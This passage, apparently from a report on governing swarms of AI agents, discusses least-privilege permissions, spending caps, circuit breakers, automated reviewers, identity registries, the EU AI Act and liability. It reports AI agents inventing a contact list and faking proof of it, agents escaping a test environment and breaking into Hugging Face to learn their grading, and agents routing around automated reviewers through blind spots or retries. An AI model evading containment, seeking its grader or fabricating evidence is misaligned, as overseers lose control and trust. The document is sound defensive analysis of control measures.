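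People who can't follow a proof need an explanation, a critique or a way to check it by computer, whereas a supervisor who can understand each invoice but has too many to check needs more reviewers, fewer or slower payments, or limits on what each clerk can do.

Carro and colleagues provide some evidence that adding reviewers does little to make up for a lack of understanding. They tried panels of three to seven AI judges, and no method of combining the judges' views significantly improved accuracy. When panels of similar judges discussed a question, correct minorities gave in more often than incorrect ones. Human panels did better. With votes weighted by confidence, their accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, slightly more than individuals' accuracy did. More reviewers may therefore help a little with hard questions if they don't all make the same mistakes.

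The two kinds of gap can also overlap. A reviewer who would understand a contract in an hour may not understand it in ten seconds, so a lack of time can look like a lack of ability. A critic that points to the dangerous clause could help even if the reviewer is as able as the AI. And if running many copies improved the work so much that skilled reviewers with plenty of time couldn't judge it, methods such as debate would again serve their original purpose.

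## Controls that are needed whatever the capability gap

A company can limit a clerk's payments to $10,000 a day, and the limit applies equally to a trainee and a financial genius. The company can limit an AI agent in the same way without understanding the agent's reasoning. The table lists such controls and shows how each one handles high volume, high speed and shared weights.

| Control | Volume | Speed | Shared weights |
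|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Fewer actions need review | A fast agent can damage less | A shared error reaches less |
| Caps on rate, spending and number of agents | Actions stay within review capacity | Harm builds up more slowly | Fewer copies repeat an error |
| Delays and separate approval | People can concentrate on the few actions that matter most | People have time to respond | A repeated error may show up before it does harm |
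| Automatic stops | Little help | Software responds in a fraction of a second | One stop can halt every copy |
| Logs and named owners | Staff can trace bad actions and repair them | Little help | Staff can find copies that made the same error |
| Agent identity and proof of personhood | Fake accounts become scarcer | Little help | Copies can't easily pose as separate people |
| Automated review | Software can check every action | Software keeps pace | No help if the reviewer has the same weights |
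| Reviewers built from different models | Little help | Little help | Some help |
| More capacity for defenders | People can deal with more reports and attacks | Repairs come sooner | Little help |

### Permissions enforced outside the agent

Computer security has long followed the principle of least privilege, which is to give each person or program access only to what it needs for its job. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, applies the principle to AI. An agent that pays invoices needs to read invoices and orders and send money to known suppliers. It doesn't need to add suppliers, change their bank details or delete records, and if it can't do those things, nobody has to review its attempts.

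An instruction such as "never delete anything" is much weaker than a permission, because an agent can misread or ignore it. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose putting separate software between agents and their tools, so that control doesn't rely on the agents' self-restraint. The software compares each action with a written description of what the agents may do, pauses when the description requires human approval, and keeps a record. Luo and Leon-Garcia have built a prototype of some of the main parts.

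Agents that give work to other agents can get around narrow permissions. Suppose the invoice agent can't change a supplier's bank details, so it asks the agent that maintains supplier records to do it. That agent has the permission, and language models tend to treat incoming instructions as legitimate, so it may comply. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, suggests checking authority at every sensitive action instead of once at the start of a job. An agent that delegates work should also pass on only the permissions the task needs.

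Someone has to work out what access each job requires, and agents with too little get stuck or keep asking for more. Permissions also can't prevent harm from actions the job allows. For example, an agent allowed to pay known suppliers can still pay a forged invoice in a known supplier's name.

### Caps, delays and automatic stops

Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which a Claude model ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's offices. The model lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A spending cap would have limited the loss without anyone having to predict these specific mistakes.

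Reid and colleagues suggest caps on how many other agents an agent can start, how often it can call other software and how much computing it can use. Agents can also have time limits. Without one, an agent may keep working after the agent that started it has shut down. Caps should apply to the total as well as to each agent, because 500 agents with a limit of $1,000 each can together spend $500,000.

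A company can also base its caps on how much its reviewers can handle. It would set a maximum load for each reviewer and watch for signs of overload, such as a growing queue, less time spent on each request, or more planted errors that reviewers miss. When the load is too high, it would slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers, all of which Reid and colleagues list as options. Each option loses some of the speed or savings that agents offer, and a competitor that skips the caps may get more done.

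Delays matter most just before an action takes effect outside the company. Staff can restore a file on their own server, but once money or data has reached another organisation, they need that organisation's cooperation or a court's help to get it back. A firm could let its agents prepare payments all day but hold them for a single evening batch, released only after someone with separate authority has checked the total and any new recipients. Suppliers would wait a few hours longer for payment, and the check would still miss a forged invoice for a normal amount from a familiar name.

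Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend circuit breakers, which halt a system when a measurement crosses a limit, as the exchange's computers did during the flash crash. With many agents, false alarms become a problem. If a circuit breaker trips by mistake once every 1,000 hours of an agent's work, a firm with one agent will have a false stop about twice a year. A firm with 500 agents will have one every two hours, and if each false stop halts every agent, staff will soon loosen the limit.

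The firm could halt only the agent that triggered the stop, but a real fault in one copy is probably present in the others. As a compromise, it could halt one agent at first, then all of them if three stops occur in the same hour. If false stops occur independently, this will happen only about once every 70 hours. Either way, halting an agent must also halt any other agents it has started.

### Owners, identities and proof of personhood

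When something goes wrong, people need to know which agent did it and who is responsible for that agent. Reid and colleagues suggest giving every running copy its own identity, logging its actions and messages, and linking each identity to a named owner. If agents share one account or borrow an employee's login, the log shows only the account, not which agent used it. A company can't deter an agent by threatening to sack it, but holding the owner responsible gives them a reason to set sensible limits in advance.

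The owner needs enough time and authority to oversee the agents. Naming one manager as the owner of ten thousand AI clerks gives people someone to blame but doesn't improve oversight. Even complete logs may not reveal the cause of a harm, since it may have come from many actions that were each reasonable. In that case it helps if someone is responsible for the whole system as well as for each agent.

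Logs inside a company don't help a social media platform find a thousand fake personas. The platform could instead require proof of personhood for every account, which lets people show that they are real and distinct human beings, ideally without revealing who they are. One operator would then need a thousand people's credentials to run a thousand personas. But people can sell or rent out their credentials. At $100 each, near the price that scam operations paid for identities, a thousand would cost $100,000, which would deter many fraudsters but not a government. The check also shows only that a person holds the account, and an AI could still write every post. Strict checks would shut out people who lack documents and could endanger people who need to stay anonymous.

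### Automated review

An automated reviewer, such as the one in Claude Code's auto mode, can allow a proposed action, block it or refer it to a person. It can work at the speed of the agents it checks, and in Anthropic's experiment it caught many more dangerous commands than the human testers did.

An automated reviewer can keep reading every request as volume grows, but it also misses more harmful actions. At the 17% miss rate Anthropic reported for auto mode, it would miss 17 harmful actions out of 100 and 170 out of 1,000.

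The misses are probably concentrated in certain kinds of action. A reviewer might catch every attempt to delete a database but allow every payment to a certain kind of fake supplier. An attacker who found that blind spot could exploit it repeatedly. An agent could also find it by accident while looking for another way to finish a job after an action was blocked. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. Claude Code's auto mode limits such retries by asking the user after three blocks in a row.

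A reviewer built from another developer's model should miss some different things, so Reid and colleagues suggest mixing models. They also describe a case where mixing didn't help. In mid-2025, models from several companies were organising an event together in the AI Village, a public experiment with AI agents. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked a Claude model to look it up. The Claude model created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

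Reviewers should give their verdicts before they see anyone else's. Where possible, a company should also use checks that don't involve a language model. A short program that compares the account number on an invoice with the one on file shares no weights with the agent, and nothing else written on the invoice can change its result.

Automated review has drawbacks besides the computing it requires. To judge whether a payment is what the user wanted, the reviewer may have to read the user's messages and files. This gives another system access to sensitive information, which violates the principle of least privilege. Narayanan and Kapoor raise the same problem for models meant to judge whether a user intends harm. Companies may also be tempted to train agents on the reviewer's verdicts, which are plentiful and inexpensive. Reid and colleagues suggest keeping such verdicts out of training, because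 agents could learn to get past the reviewer instead of behaving better.

### Five reviewers for 500 agents

Suppose a firm has 500 agents that make 10,000 requests an hour, and only five people to review them. The table uses invented figures to show how three controls could reduce the number of requests that reach those five people.

| Control | What happens each hour | Requests left for people |
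|---|---|---|
| None | Agents ask before every action that might matter | 10,000 |
| Narrow permissions | Agents no longer ask about 7,000 actions in a sealed-off test environment, and software refuses 1,000 that are outside their jobs | 2,000 |
| Delays | 1,500 actions go ahead, but staff can undo them for 48 hours | 500 |
| Automated review | Software allows or blocks 400 and refers the rest | 100 |

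Each hour, the reviewers also check a random 1% of the actions that staff can still undo, which is 15 actions, and five planted errors. This brings the total to 120 checks an hour, or 24 per reviewer, which allows two and a half minutes for each check.

Permissions make the biggest difference, and they don't require any AI. If they removed only half the requests instead of 80%, and the later controls worked as well as before, the five people would have about 290 items an hour to review and only a minute for each. Nights are also a problem. If the agents kept working for 16 hours after the reviewers went home, they would leave 1,600 referred requests, which the team would need more than 13 hours to clear. The firm could hire a night shift or run far fewer agents at night.

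Some harmful actions would still get through. Suppose five of the 500 requests that reach automated review each hour are harmful. At a miss rate of 17%, the software would allow nearly seven harmful requests in an eight-hour day. The firm could add a second automated reviewer with the same miss rate and require both to approve. This would help less the more often both reviewers miss the same harmful requests.

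| Second automated reviewer | Harmful actions that both allow, per day |
|---|---|
| None | 6.8 |
| Copy of the first (error correlation 0.9) | 6.2 |
| Different model (error correlation 0.5) | 4.0 |
| Fully independent reviewer | 1.2 |

These figures assume that people refuse every harmful request the software refers to them, which is optimistic. The firm therefore still needs a cap on how much damage any one action can do.

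### Is ordinary engineering enough?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that ordinary safety engineering and security practice can provide most of what is needed to control AI. They reject requiring human approval for every action, because they expect it to become a formality or to lose out to less safe competitors. Their optimism depends on a prediction that AI won't become meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI.

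They also argue that few real tasks need superhuman speed. When one does, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast part and people keep control of the whole. But an agent can do harm quickly even when the task is not urgent, as the PocketOS agent did in nine seconds while working on a login problem.

The argument for ordinary engineering is strongest when AI is no more capable than the people who design its limits. A sufficiently capable agent might find flaws in the software that enforces those limits, since AI tools already find mistakes that curl's human reviewers miss.

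Something similar happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents broke out of their test environment. Davenport (2026) reports in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that 1,200 agents were supposed to work separately but found a way to exchange 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) explain in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that the agents were looking for information on how OpenAI was grading them.

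Kapoor and Narayanan describe their view of such incidents as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. Many people in AI safety treat them as a crisis for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The Hugging Face break-in is a reason to work on both isolation and alignment, since better isolation would have contained the agents, and they wouldn't have tried to get out if they had been better aligned.

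The two sides may agree more than their slogans suggest. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the original essay, calls it "deeply wrong" to think that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs, but accepts that the essay's policy conclusions may be correct. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, favour a broad range of defences, including alignment. They think the most neglected of these is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

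A portfolio of safeguards protects people only if the safeguards don't all fail together. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that blocking one route to disaster may leave others open, and that safeguards can share a weakness. For example, if the permission software, the automated reviewer and the logs all run on one server, an intruder who takes over that server could disable all three.

Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents, would outlaw large swarms of them. He thinks people can keep track of only a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". He quotes Google DeepMind researchers who regard ease of monitoring as critical. They expect agents to monitor one another, but he wants people to do it.

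A ban would have the advantage of not depending on anyone building a perfect container or reviewer, but it would be hard to define. If 500 employees each run nine agents on the same project, a regulator would have to decide whether that is 500 small groups or one swarm of 4,500. A strict ban would also rule out projects like the search for the Navier–Stokes proof, while criminals would ignore it. Even with few agents to supervise, people may not pay attention. The testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment were each supervising a single coding session.

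### What the EU's oversight rule covers

A law could require companies to show that they can oversee however many agents they run, instead of limiting the number. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to this. It requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use, with measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. A regulator could argue that five people can't effectively oversee 10,000 requests an hour. But the article sets no ratio of reviewers to actions and no maximum response time. It specifies a number of people only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

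Many agents fall outside the rule. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use is in one of eight listed areas, such as education or justice. The rule would cover an AI system that helped a government decide whether to reclaim welfare benefits, as Robodebt did, but generally not an agent that pays a company's invoices or edits its code.

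Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to systems that people want to run with little human involvement. The Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when a company starts using it and that its risks then stay fairly stable. But if a firm goes from ten copies of a model to 500, its five reviewers have fifty times as much to check, even though the model and its purpose may not have changed.

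The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk AI, including Article 14, to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

### Who pays when the harm falls on outsiders

A company has a strong reason to improve its controls after losing its own database, but much less reason when someone else bears the loss. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that steamboat operators and meatpackers once competed by neglecting safety because others bore the consequences, and that such races end when regulation makes companies bear them.

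Courts can already make companies pay for harm their AI systems cause in some cases. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a Canadian case in which Air Canada unsuccessfully argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other alleged attacks, claiming that the company endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

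A victim first has to find out whose agent caused the harm. Existing technical systems can show that an agent had permission to act without showing who is legally responsible for it, a problem Blycha and colleagues call the legal attribution gap. They propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in which a registry would link each agent to an identified person or company. Software would check the agent's legal authority at the moment of each action, and the agent's owner or a regulator could withdraw that authority with immediate effect. The proposal still needs testing, and it can't control agents whose owners don't register them. Businesses could refuse to deal with unregistered agents, but scam victims won't know to check whether an agent is registered.

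Blycha and colleagues leave open whether companies should face strict liability, which would make them pay for harm their agents cause even if the companies had been careful. Strict liability would give companies a reason to count the expected harm from each extra agent as a cost. But they would need insurance, and insurers would have to cover losses that thousands of copies might cause on the same day.

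Liability would do little to help volunteers like curl's maintainers. Suppose 500 people each have an agent that sends the project one accurate bug report. None of them has done anything wrong, but together they have created months of work. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, asks whether people harmed by an outcome that many agents produced can reach someone with the authority to put it right, and in this case nobody has that authority.

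Projects could ask for a refundable deposit with each report. Suppose the deposit is $36, about what it cost to check one finding in the example from Contrast Security. A sender whose reports are right 90% of the time would lose an average of $3.60 per report, and one who is right 5% of the time would lose $34.20. This would discourage careless senders and some honest ones who can't afford it. But it wouldn't pay for the time maintainers spend on accurate reports, which made up most of curl's extra work in 2026.

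Narayanan and Kapoor want defenders to have powerful AI, and point to Google's use of language models to find flaws in open-source software. But curl's team already has more findings than it can fix. It needs people to write, test and release the fixes, and the maintainers now bear much of that cost. AI companies that search the code and businesses that use curl in their products could pay for the extra staff. Microsoft and GitHub bore part of the cost in their pilot.
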